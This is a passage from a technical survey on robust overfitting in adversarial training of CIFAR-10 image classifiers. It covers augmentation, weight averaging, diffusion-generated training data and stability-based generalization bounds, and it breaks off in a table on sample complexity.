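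## Data augmentation and additional data

Unlike weight averaging and soft labels, two other remedies change the images the network trains on. Data augmentation alters each image at random every time the network trains on it, while the other remedy adds new images. In 2020, several groups found that augmentation beyond the usual random crops did no better than early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues outperformed early stopping by combining augmentation with weight averaging.

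### Four augmentations

The usual augmentation on CIFAR-10 is pad-and-crop, which adds 4 pixels to every side of a 32-by-32 image and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 square. This gives 81 possible crops, or 162 with random left–right flips. Cutout fills a random square with the dataset's average colour, and mixup blends two whole images and their labels.

CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. If a patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph, the target is 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog".

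All four augmentations are applied before the attack. Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmenting after the attack worked significantly worse, because a patch can destroy part of the adversarial perturbation.

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that removing any part of the default data augmentation lowered robust accuracy and made robust overfitting worse. With no augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training.

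### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs and lowered the learning rate tenfold after two-thirds of the training. They also kept an exponential moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.999. With batches of 512 images, most of that average comes from about the last ten epochs.

Without averaging, robust accuracy fell after the learning-rate drop with pad-and-crop and with cutout, but not with mixup or CutMix. Peak robust accuracy was about the same with cutout and CutMix as with pad-and-crop, and lower with mixup. Comparing only the best checkpoints, as the 2020 studies mainly did, would therefore have shown no benefit from cutout, mixup or CutMix.

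With averaging, robust accuracy still declined slowly under pad-and-crop, but under CutMix it kept rising until the end of training and finished well above the best pad-and-crop result. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, measured with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. The CutMix figure without averaging is calculated from a difference the paper reports.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain in points |
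|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 4.97 |

When both used averaging, CutMix also had higher clean accuracy than pad-and-crop (86.09% against 84.32%). CutMix helped a ResNet-18 less, raising its robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowering its clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%.

### Why averaging helps some augmentations more

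Rebuffi and colleagues think that an averaged network acts like an ensemble of the network's earlier versions, provided the outputs change roughly linearly across the weights in the average. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Under pad-and-crop, the later versions are less accurate, so including them makes the averaged network worse. Under CutMix, accuracy stays level after the learning-rate drop, so every version is worth including.

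They checked this on three checkpoints from one CutMix run. The checkpoints had nearly the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified about 888 that the other two classified correctly. A majority vote would correct all of those mistakes, although an attack aimed at the combined network could cause new ones.

The best length for the average also fits their explanation. With CutMix, longer averages were always better. With pad-and-crop, the best decay was 0.9925, which covers only about one and a half epochs, and longer averages included too many overfitted versions of the model.

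The results without augmentation fit this explanation less well. Overfitting was worst there, yet averaging helped more than it did with CutMix. One possible reason is that the best checkpoint comes very early without augmentation, while the learning rate is still high and the weights are moving a lot. Averaging would cancel much of that movement even if the versions weren't equally good.

The comparison also leaves the role of the labels unclear. Mixup and CutMix mix labels, whereas pad-and-crop and cutout keep them one-hot. Soft labels reduce robust overfitting on their own, so they could explain part of the difference.

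Mixup gained only about a point over pad-and-crop and worked best when it barely blended the images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while a patch leaves the rest of the image intact.

### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tested whether augmentation could work without averaging. They first separated two properties of an augmentation. To measure hardness, they took a network trained without augmentation and divided its robust accuracy on ordinary test images by its robust accuracy on augmented ones:

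$$\text{hardness} = \frac{A(\text{test images})}{A(\text{augmented test images})}$$

Their network had a robust accuracy of 46.93% on ordinary test images. An augmentation that lowers this to 30% has a hardness of 1.56 (46.93 / 30). Diversity is the variety of images an augmentation can produce at a given hardness. Rotation by a fixed angle gives two versions of an image, one for each direction, while a small cutout square can go in hundreds of places in the image.

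Li and Spratling then trained a narrow network, WRN-34-1, with twelve different transformations. With a few exceptions, harder augmentation reduced the fall in robust accuracy. Up to a point, it also raised final robust accuracy but usually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond that point, the network could no longer fit the images well, and both accuracies dropped even though overfitting decreased.

More diversity generally did not have this drawback. In one comparison, cutout blanked out either the same place in every image or a random place each time. The random version greatly reduced the fall and raised both clean and robust accuracy at almost every level of hardness. Earlier attempts may have failed because they used augmentations tuned for ordinary training, where greater hardness does less harm.

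Li and Spratling acknowledge a flaw in the hardness measure. Removing nearly all the colour from the test images made them considerably harder for the original network, but training on such images was no better than training without augmentation. The formula measures how poorly a network performs on altered images it was not trained on, and a network that trains on them may fit them easily.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the problem to a different mismatch: strongly altered images no longer resemble the test images. Its method trains on simple and complex augmentations together. *AROID* (2023) instead trains a second model to choose a suitable augmentation for each image.

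### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling used their findings to design an augmentation called IDBH. It flips the image, crops it, changes its colour or shape, and erases a random rectangle, applying each step with a set probability. The crop removes a random number of rows and columns from the edges, up to a set limit, and puts what remains at a random position on a black background.

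They compared IDBH with other augmentations on a ResNet-18, using PGD training and averaging the results over three runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

| Augmentation | No weight averaging, best → final | Fall in points | Weight averaging, best → final | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21 → 42.46 | 5.75 | 49.18 → 42.93 | 6.25 |
| Cutout | 49.18 → 47.75 | 1.43 | 50.18 → 48.76 | 1.42 |
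| CutMix | 49.73 → 48.09 | 1.64 | 50.57 → 47.50 | 3.07 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15 → 48.71 | 0.44 | 49.53 → 49.59 | −0.06 |
| IDBH | 50.74 → 49.99 | 0.75 | 51.49 → 50.77 | 0.72 |

Without averaging, IDBH finished 1.78 points above the best pad-and-crop checkpoint. Augmentation alone can therefore beat early stopping. IDBH doesn't mix labels, so this gain doesn't require soft labels either.

Averaging raised the peak by a point or less in every row, and CutMix gained no more from it than pad-and-crop did, but on the WRN-28-10 CutMix gained about five points. The ResNet-18 is much smaller, and Li and Spratling also used a milder form of CutMix. Under their settings, about 62% of patches are meant to cover less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the image, compared with 20% in Rebuffi and colleagues' version. Most of their images were therefore close to ordinary photographs, which may be why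 CutMix still overfitted.

The AutoAugment row settles an earlier disagreement by showing that AutoAugment nearly removes the fall in robust accuracy, but that most of its apparent gain in robustness came from testing with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* had reported that AutoAugment both reduced robust overfitting and raised peak robust accuracy. Li and Spratling confirmed the large gain under PGD, but under AutoAttack the final network was only half a point above the best pad-and-crop checkpoint.

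Larger networks still overfit with IDBH. On a WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 55.83% at the best checkpoint to 54.01% at the last. A weaker version of IDBH with weight averaging reached a higher peak, 57.70%, but then lost 3.61 points. Replacing the averaging with adversarial weight perturbation gave 57.88% at the best checkpoint and 57.68% at the last. Li and Spratling hadn't tuned IDBH for this network, so a harder version might have reduced the fall further. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) uses IDBH in a different training recipe and reports no fall, because the last checkpoint was also the best.

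### Unlabelled images

Augmented images are still versions of the same photographs. In an earlier version of their paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues made 10,000 images with each of mixup, cutout and CutMix, and found the most similar CIFAR-10 image for each one. The matches came mostly from the training set. Matches for new images from a large web collection were spread across the training and test sets, so the new images added variety that augmentation did not.

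Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 of these web images to the training data for their WRN-28-10, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier. Robust overfitting disappeared, even without weight averaging and with the same tenfold drop in the learning rate. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy further.

Adding CutMix to the extra images helped only a large network. It lowered the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of a WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, from 65.88% to 66.56%. When there is no overfitting left to prevent, harder images help only a network with the capacity to fit them.

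### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model can supply new images without an outside dataset. It learns to remove noise from training images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image in a series of steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* uses a model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The model generates images of a requested class, so every image comes with a label.

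The paper varies the number of generated images while holding the amount of training fixed. Each run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images. In runs that used generated images, they made up 70% of each epoch, so a smaller pool of them meant more repetition. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10, and the repetition figures are calculated from these settings.

| Generated images | Times each one appears | Best epoch | Best → final | Fall in points |
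|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% → 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% → 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% → 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% → 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% → 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% → 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% → 64.51% | 0.02 |

As the pool of images grew, the peak came later and the drop after it shrank, disappearing at 500,000 images. Every run used weight averaging and label smoothing, including the one that lost 9.08 points, so those two methods together were not enough to prevent the drop.

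The attack, the perturbation budget, the loss and the learning-rate schedule were also the same throughout, so none of them can be enough to cause robust overfitting, although each may contribute when data is scarce. The same is probably true of unsuitable labels, because an attack should distort a generated image about as much as a real one.

With 20 million generated images, longer training also improved robust accuracy instead of reducing it. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400, and no run lost more than 0.05 points after its best checkpoint. In the longest run, the network saw each original photograph about 480 times. Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after fewer than 90 passes through the photographs and then fell by almost ten points. Repeating the photographs evidently doesn't reduce accuracy on test images when they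 make up only a fifth of the training data.

The main drawback is the computation required. Generating 5 million images took about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs, and training for 2,400 epochs took nearly six days on the same hardware.

### What makes generated images useful

Better generated images gave more robust networks. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With 1 million generated images, five denoising steps gave an FID of 35.5 and 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.5 and 62.81% accuracy, and twenty gave an FID of 1.8 and 63.35% accuracy. Even the network trained with the five-step images was more accurate than the network trained without generated images, which peaked at 54.37%.

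In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) doubt that quality is the most important factor. They point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If so, the benefit could come partly from making hard examples a smaller share of the training data, since networks trained only on easy CIFAR-10 images barely overfit.

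*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* suggests the opposite, that some of the generated images are hard to classify under attack. Its evidence is that accuracy on the training images fell as the pool grew. But a network trained on each image 14 times will fit the images less closely than one trained on each image 280 times, whether or not they are hard. Training on equally large pools of easy and hard generated images would be a better test.

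Further augmentation did not improve robust accuracy in these experiments. With 1 million generated images, pad-and-crop with flips reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, while five other augmentations, including CutMix and IDBH, reached between 62.81% and 63.30%.

### Robust overfitting at larger scale

In their scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so memorizing images couldn't directly raise its training accuracy. They fitted a formula in which the test loss only falls as the number of images grows, and it accurately predicted runs they had left out of the fit. The networks could still learn quirks of the generated images that real photographs lack, but these results show no sign that this eventually lowers robust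 accuracy.

More recent evidence at this scale is less direct. Huang and colleagues call training on generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They train on up to 50 million generated images, but their main comparison gives one accuracy per run, so it can't show whether accuracy fell during training. The comparison includes IKL, a method with a modified KL loss that they group with remedies for robust overfitting. IKL gained 1.88 points under AutoAttack without generated images and 0.44 with 20 million of them. The two results come from different networks, but IKL should gain less if there was little overfitting left to prevent.

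Robust overfitting is still easy to reproduce on the original 50,000 images. Wei and colleagues observed it in 2025, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reported it in 2026 with both PGD training and TRADES. The 2026 paper examined test images that the network classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The final network still classified the clean versions correctly, but had become much more sensitive to small perturbations.

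## Stability and training-dynamics theories

Several theories try to derive robust overfitting from the training algorithm. The first used uniform stability, which measures how much a trained network depends on any single training example. More recent work analyzes how the weights change during training.

### Uniform stability

Let $A(S)$ be the weights that a training algorithm $A$ produces from a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $h(\theta, z)$ be the loss under attack on example $z$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

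$$\sup_z \mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S),z)-h(A(S'),z)\big]\le s$$

The expectation is over the random choices made in training, such as the order of the images. If $s$ is 0.01, replacing one training image can't raise the expected loss on any image by more than 0.01.

This limits the generalization gap. Take a new example $z'$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Both examples come from the same distribution, so swapping their names changes no expectation. The expected loss on $z_i$ after training on $S$ therefore equals the expected loss on $z'$ after training on $S^{(i)}$, and

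$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}]=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(S),z')-h(A(S^{(i)}),z')\big]\le s$$

Every term compares two training sets that differ in one example, so none can exceed $s$.

### A kink in the worst-case loss

A loss is smooth if its gradient changes gradually as the weights change. When the loss is also convex, a small enough gradient step on the same example never moves two sets of weights further apart. Two training runs on datasets that differ in one example then drift apart only at the steps that use that example. With $n$ examples, this is about one step in $n$, so more data makes ordinary training more stable.

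An attack can make a smooth loss non-smooth. Suppose a model predicts $wx$, its loss is $(wx-y)^2$, and the training example is $x=1$, $y=1$, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. If $w$ is just below 1, the prediction is too low and the worst input is 0.9, which gives a gradient of −0.18. If $w$ is just above 1, the worst input is 1.1 and the gradient is 0.22. The ordinary gradient passes smoothly through zero at $w=1$, but the worst-case gradient jumps by 0.40. Two runs with almost equal weights on either side of 1 would be 0.40 times the learning rate apart after one step on the same example.

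Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, find that the adversarial loss in linear regression has kinks where the prediction is exactly right and where the weights are zero. They add that overfitting makes attacks unstable, because once the loss on a training image is nearly zero and flat, no attack direction is clearly the worst, and a slight change in the weights can produce a very different perturbation.

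### Two bounds

Xing and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is convex in the weights and changes by at most $L$ per unit change in them, and that the weights stay within a ball of radius $r$. With learning rate $\alpha_t$ at step $t$, the expected distance between the weights from two neighbouring datasets is then at most of order

$$\min\Big\{r,\; L\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\alpha_t^2}+\frac{L}{n}\sum_t\alpha_t\Big\}$$

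After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the two terms in the sum are $L\alpha\sqrt T$ and $L\alpha T/n$, and only the second shrinks with more data. A tiny learning rate and a very long run could make both small. Xing and colleagues derive $T=n^2$ and $\alpha=n^{-3/2}$. For 50,000 images, that means 2.5 billion steps at a learning rate of about 0.00000009, compared with about 78,000 steps in the standard run.

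The perturbation budget doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound is no smaller for a negligible attack than for a strong one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, corrected this with stronger assumptions. They also limit how fast the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights can change, to $L_\theta$ per unit change in the weights and $L_z$ per unit change in the input. The worst-case gradient can then jump by at most $2L_z\epsilon$, the same kind of limit as in Dong and colleagues' theorem on unstable gradients. If the loss is convex and the learning rate never exceeds $1/L_\theta$,

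$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}]\le L\Big(2L_z\epsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_t\alpha_t$$

The proof bounds how far the weights can drift apart in two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. A step on a shared example adds at most $2L_z\epsilon\alpha_t$ to the distance between the weights. Each step has probability $1/n$ of using the differing example, in which case it adds at most $2L\alpha_t$. Summing these contributions over all steps and multiplying by $L$ bounds the difference in loss.

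When the attack budget $\epsilon$ is zero, this bound reduces to the known bound for ordinary training. With $L=L_z=1$, $\epsilon=8/255$ and $n=50{,}000$ images, the attack term $2L_z\epsilon$ is 0.063 and the data term $2L/n$ is 0.00004. The attack term is about 1,570 times the data term, so collecting more images hardly changes the bound.

Xiao and colleagues then add a standard bound on the remaining training error, which shrinks as training continues. The total falls at first and later rises, like the test loss in robust overfitting. It is lowest at

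$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\epsilon+2L^2/n}}$$

where $D$ is the initial distance from the best weights. With the same numbers, ordinary training could run about 40 times as long as adversarial training before its bound began to rise.

### Does the bound explain the fall?

A growing upper bound allows the gap to grow, but doesn't show that it does or that test accuracy falls. The table shows a more specific problem by applying Xiao and colleagues' bound to the standard learning-rate schedule, again with $L=L_z=1$ and ignoring momentum.

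| Epochs | Learning rate | Growth of the bound | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 245.5 | Rises |
| 101–150 | 0.01 | 12.3 | Jumps, then falls |
| 151–200 | 0.001 | 1.2 | Falls further |

About 95% of the bound's growth comes before the first learning-rate drop, while the network is still becoming more robust. The bound then nearly levels off just as robust overfitting begins. Choosing other values for $L$ and $L_z$ rescales every row equally, so it doesn't change when the growth occurs. The square-root term in Xing and colleagues' bound has the same problem: it is about 19.8 at epoch 100 and barely changes afterwards.

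The size of the bound is no more informative, since it reaches 259, whereas uniform guessing gives a loss of only 2.3. The bound also assumes convexity, which real networks don't satisfy. Xiao and colleagues' non-convex version also grows with the number of steps, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/t$, much faster than it does in practice.

The theory matches experiments better when the learning rate is constant. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at a rate of 0.01, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. The fall was nearly linear in time at small budgets and closer to the square root of time at large ones. They do not explain this difference, but it may arise because both bounds matter. If constants are ignored, the numbers above make the square-root bound the tighter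 one after about 4,000 steps at 2/255 and about 160 steps at 10/255.

Lower bounds exist, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem. Xing and colleagues constructed a smooth, convex ordinary loss for which adversarial training with some budget moves the weights apart by at least order

$$\min\{1,T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt T+\alpha T/n$$

Xiao and colleagues have a similar result in which the first term grows with the size of the gradient jumps, and they infer that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between $\epsilon\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon T$. This doesn't follow, because both results show that some loss functions behave badly, not that a neural network's loss does. Both results also concern the distance between weights, and two quite different sets of weights can give the same predictions.

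*Does Order Matter* has a lower bound on the robust generalization gap itself, for squared loss and l-2 attacks. If the labels have unavoidable noise variance $\sigma^2$, the clean training loss is $\hat R_0$, and the prediction changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the input, then

$$\text{gap}\ge\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+K\epsilon\big)^2$$

With $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $K\epsilon=0.1$, lowering the training loss from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the guaranteed gap from 0.01 to 0.06. So fitting the noise in the training data closely enough must open a gap. But this also happens without an attack, and a larger attack budget weakens the guarantee, so the bound doesn't explain why attacks make overfitting worse. The gap can also grow because training loss falls, without any drop in test accuracy.

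The strongest evidence that the attack term isn't the main cause comes from training with more data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, adding enough generated images eliminated the fall in robust accuracy without any change to the schedule, budget or number of steps. The attack term doesn't depend on the number of images, so it should have been about as large in every run, and most of the fall evidently came from something that more data can fix.

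### Algorithms designed to be stable

Even a loose bound can suggest useful changes to training. Xing and colleagues add random noise to the weights and inputs before each attack, so that training seldom lands exactly on a kink in the loss. The noise narrowed the generalization gap on CIFAR-10. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap, while a cyclic learning rate helps only by allowing a shorter run.

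A later method removes the attack term altogether. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, introduce a second set of weights, $u$, and minimize

$$\min_u\min_w\Big[\hat h(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|^2\Big]$$

where $\hat h$ is the average loss on attacked training images. The best solutions are the same as for the original loss, because setting $u=w$ makes the penalty zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

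1. Update $w$ by gradient descent on the attacked images, while the penalty pulls it towards $u$.
2. Replace $u$ with a weighted average of $u$ and the new $w$.

For large enough $p$, the first problem is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as a fixed parabola. Replacing one of $n$ examples then moves its solution by at most $2L/(pn)$, even if the loss has kinks. The second problem is smooth. For non-convex losses, the resulting stability bound is of order $T^q/n$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1, compared with $T^q\epsilon+T^q/n$ for ordinary gradient descent. The convex version of the guarantee requires solving the first problem to within about $1/(pn)$ of its exact solution.

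The method reduced robust overfitting in their experiments. However, its second set of weights is a running average, and they acknowledge that stochastic weight averaging plays a similar role. The benefit may therefore come from averaging and from limiting how far the weights can move, whether or not kinks caused the overfitting.

Other work changes the analysis or the attack:

- *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) studies a method that updates the perturbations and the weights simultaneously. Its bounds suggest a smaller generalization gap than when the attack finishes before each weight update.
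- *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks with Smooth Activation* (2024) extends stability analysis to two-layer networks without assumptions about the data distribution.
- *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case over all datasets with a measure that depends on the data.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that the data-dependent bound and the 2022 bound don't vanish as the number of images grows. They attribute this to the sign function in PGD. A tiny change in the weights can move a pixel's gradient from slightly negative to slightly positive, which flips its step from $-\alpha$ to $+\alpha$ (α is now the attack's step size) and can produce a very different perturbation.

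Their own bound does shrink with more data when the attack used for testing responds gradually to the weights. When that attack is PGD with signs, the bound approaches a constant instead. The dependence on training time is far worse than in earlier bounds, because for non-convex losses it contains the sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q\,\Gamma}{\beta}\Big)^t$$

where $q$ measures how sharply the training attack responds to the weights, and Γ and β limit how fast the ordinary gradient changes. Even with $q=0$, this exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 steps, less than a third of an epoch.

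Tian and Mao also replaced the sign function with a smooth approximation. Smoother versions gave smaller gaps, but they were weaker attacks, and networks trained on them could remain vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images. The weaker attacks could have narrowed the gap by making the training task easier. The sign function can't be necessary for robust overfitting, since Rice and colleagues also found it with l-2 attacks, which follow the gradient itself. Tian and Mao prove that a wider family of PGD-like attacks change just as abruptly when the weights change.

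### Correcting for a finite sample

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a different weakness of adversarial training, which is that the training images are only a sample. Even a perfect defence of those images may not protect new ones.

One analysis starts from a method that attacks the whole distribution of training images. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Limiting this distance to ε restricts only the average perturbation, so the attack can change some images more than others. Robust test accuracy still fell soon after the first learning-rate drop.

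Liu and colleagues therefore let the adversary make a second change. After moving the training distribution $D_n$ to some $D''$ within Wasserstein distance ε, the adversary can replace $D''$ with any $D'$ for which $\mathrm{KL}(D''\|D')\le\gamma$. Here γ is a budget for sampling error. With γ = 0.1, the adversary can put 9.5% of the probability on the worst possible inputs. Training minimizes the network's loss under the worst such $D'$.

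If the adversary's first budget in training is $\epsilon+\sigma$, for some $\sigma>0$, this training loss is at least as large as the true test loss under attacks of size ε, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}$$

Here δ is a small radius that depends on σ, and $m$ is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover all possible inputs. The guarantee holds for every setting of the weights at once, so it also applies to a network at the end of a long training run.

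The guarantee is meaningful only if γ exceeds $m\log(4/\delta)/n$, and $m$ is likely to be too large for this to be useful. Liu and colleagues argue that real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But even with two balls per direction, $m$ would be about 67 million and γ would have to exceed 1,800. The adversary could then put practically all the probability on the worst input, where no useful classifier has a low loss.

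The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. On standard benchmarks, the correction significantly reduced robust overfitting and improved robustness compared with other Wasserstein methods, with negligible extra computation. This result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that training on small-loss examples does harm, because the KL budget shifts weight from low-loss to high-loss examples.

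### Following the weights through training

Stability theories compare two finished runs, while others describe how a single run develops. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derives equations for the loss of simple models that receive a new example at every step. These models cannot overfit because they have no fixed training set to memorize, so any difficulty must come from the optimization. For least squares under an l-2 attack, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, although one can for ordinary least squares without noise.

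Xu and Zhang study networks that do overfit. They treat the weights at step $t$ as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution $Q_t$, because the random choice of batches makes the weights fluctuate around a moving centre. Its mean gives the centre, and its covariance gives the size of the fluctuations in each direction. Near a reference point $\tilde w_t$, they approximate the training loss by a quadratic function. A PAC-Bayes argument like the one for flatness then gives a bound at every step:

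$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[\text{test loss}]\le\hat h(\tilde w_t)+b_t+\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)+c_t$$

The term $b_t$ accounts for the distance between the mean and the reference point. $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction, so the third term is large when the weights fluctuate in sharply curved directions. The KL term measures how much $Q_t$ differs from a distribution $P$ fixed before training, and it grows when the fluctuations become very small. β is a free constant, and $c_t$ collects the remaining terms.

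Learning rate, curvature and gradient noise determine how widely the weights fluctuate. If α is the learning rate again, κ the momentum (the share of each update carried over to the next) and $\nu_i$ the variance of the batch gradients, then once the fluctuations have settled,

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\alpha\,\nu_i}{(1-\kappa)\big(2-\alpha\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)\big)},\qquad 0<\lambda_i<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\alpha}$$

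For the period just after a learning-rate drop, Xu and Zhang instead update the mean and covariance over short windows of training.

The second condition explains why the learning-rate drop matters. Training is unstable in directions where the curvature exceeds the limit. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each drop therefore lets the network enter regions that were too sharply curved before. Xu and Zhang argue that the network can fit attacked images closely only in such regions.

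They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the standard schedule, estimating the 20 largest curvatures and the gradient noise in those directions at each epoch. Both were small before the first learning-rate drop. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures roughly quadrupled and the noise roughly doubled. Curvature kept rising after the second drop, while robust test accuracy continued to fall. In ordinary training, curvature and noise also rose after the first drop, but they suddenly fell almost to zero after the second. This contrast is some of the clearest evidence that the two kinds of training behave differently late in a run.

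Xu and Zhang conclude that the third term of the bound, the curvature-weighted variance, drives the test curve. This term falls sharply when the learning rate drops, which matches the jump in accuracy, and then rises as curvature and noise grow. The table shows this calculation for one direction. The starting values of 10 and 1 are arbitrary, and the later values are based on the measured growth.

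| Point in training | Learning rate | Curvature | Gradient noise | Curvature-weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Soon after it | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Epoch 150 | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Soon after the second drop | 0.001 | 40 | 2 | 0.010 |

The rise between epochs 100 and 150 comes mostly from gradient noise. Greater curvature also makes the fluctuations smaller, so the two effects nearly cancel unless the curvature is close to its limit. The second drop is harder to explain. It cuts the variance well below its level at the peak of robust accuracy, as Xu and Zhang's own estimates also show, yet accuracy doesn't recover.

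This term's role in the bound is also a problem. The term comes from averaging the training loss over the fluctuating weights, so an increase in it raises training loss as well as the bound on test loss. In robust overfitting, training loss falls while test loss rises. The KL term is the part of the bound that separates the two losses, but the component of it that Xu and Zhang plot jumps when the learning rate drops and then stays roughly constant. They also estimate these terms for only 20 of about 11 million directions, so their curves do not show the full bound.

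The limit on curvature is more convincing than the variance argument. It can explain why small reductions in the learning rate did little harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and why smoother schedules delay overfitting. But Dong, Liu and Shang's network overfitted at a constant learning rate of 0.1, which the limit doesn't explain because it never changed.

### Why AWP can go too far

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) lowers the loss at weights perturbed to increase it, and the loss rises most in sharply curved directions. Xu and Zhang measured both curvature and gradient noise and found that AWP limited their growth late in training, which in turn limited the curvature-weighted variance.

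If a network needs some sharply curved directions to fit attacked images, suppressing all of them makes it underfit. The network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) had a high training loss, and its estimated bias terms gradually moved away from zero. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' observation that large weight perturbations are harmful. Xu and Zhang suggest a selective version of AWP that would penalize curvature less in the directions that carry robust features.

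## Expressive power and the data that robustness needs

Even at its peak, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below clean accuracy. The training set may be too small to single out a robust classifier, or the network may be too small to represent one. Solving one of these problems needn't solve the other. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some data distributions, the number of training examples required is greater than the size of a network that can represent the distribution.

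### How much data a robust classifier needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied the need for data in a model with two classes and Gaussian noise:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, θ* is a fixed vector of length √d, where $d$ is the number of input values, and $g$ adds independent noise to every value. The simplest learning method multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector $w$, and predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. If σ is at most of order $d^{1/4}$, a single training example gives 99% clean accuracy.

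An l-infinity attack with budget ε can change every value by ε in the more harmful direction, which lowers the correct class's score by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. Suppose $d$ is 3,072, as it is for a CIFAR-10 image, σ is 4.8, and every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated for a budget of 0.25.

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
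|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 99% | 52% |
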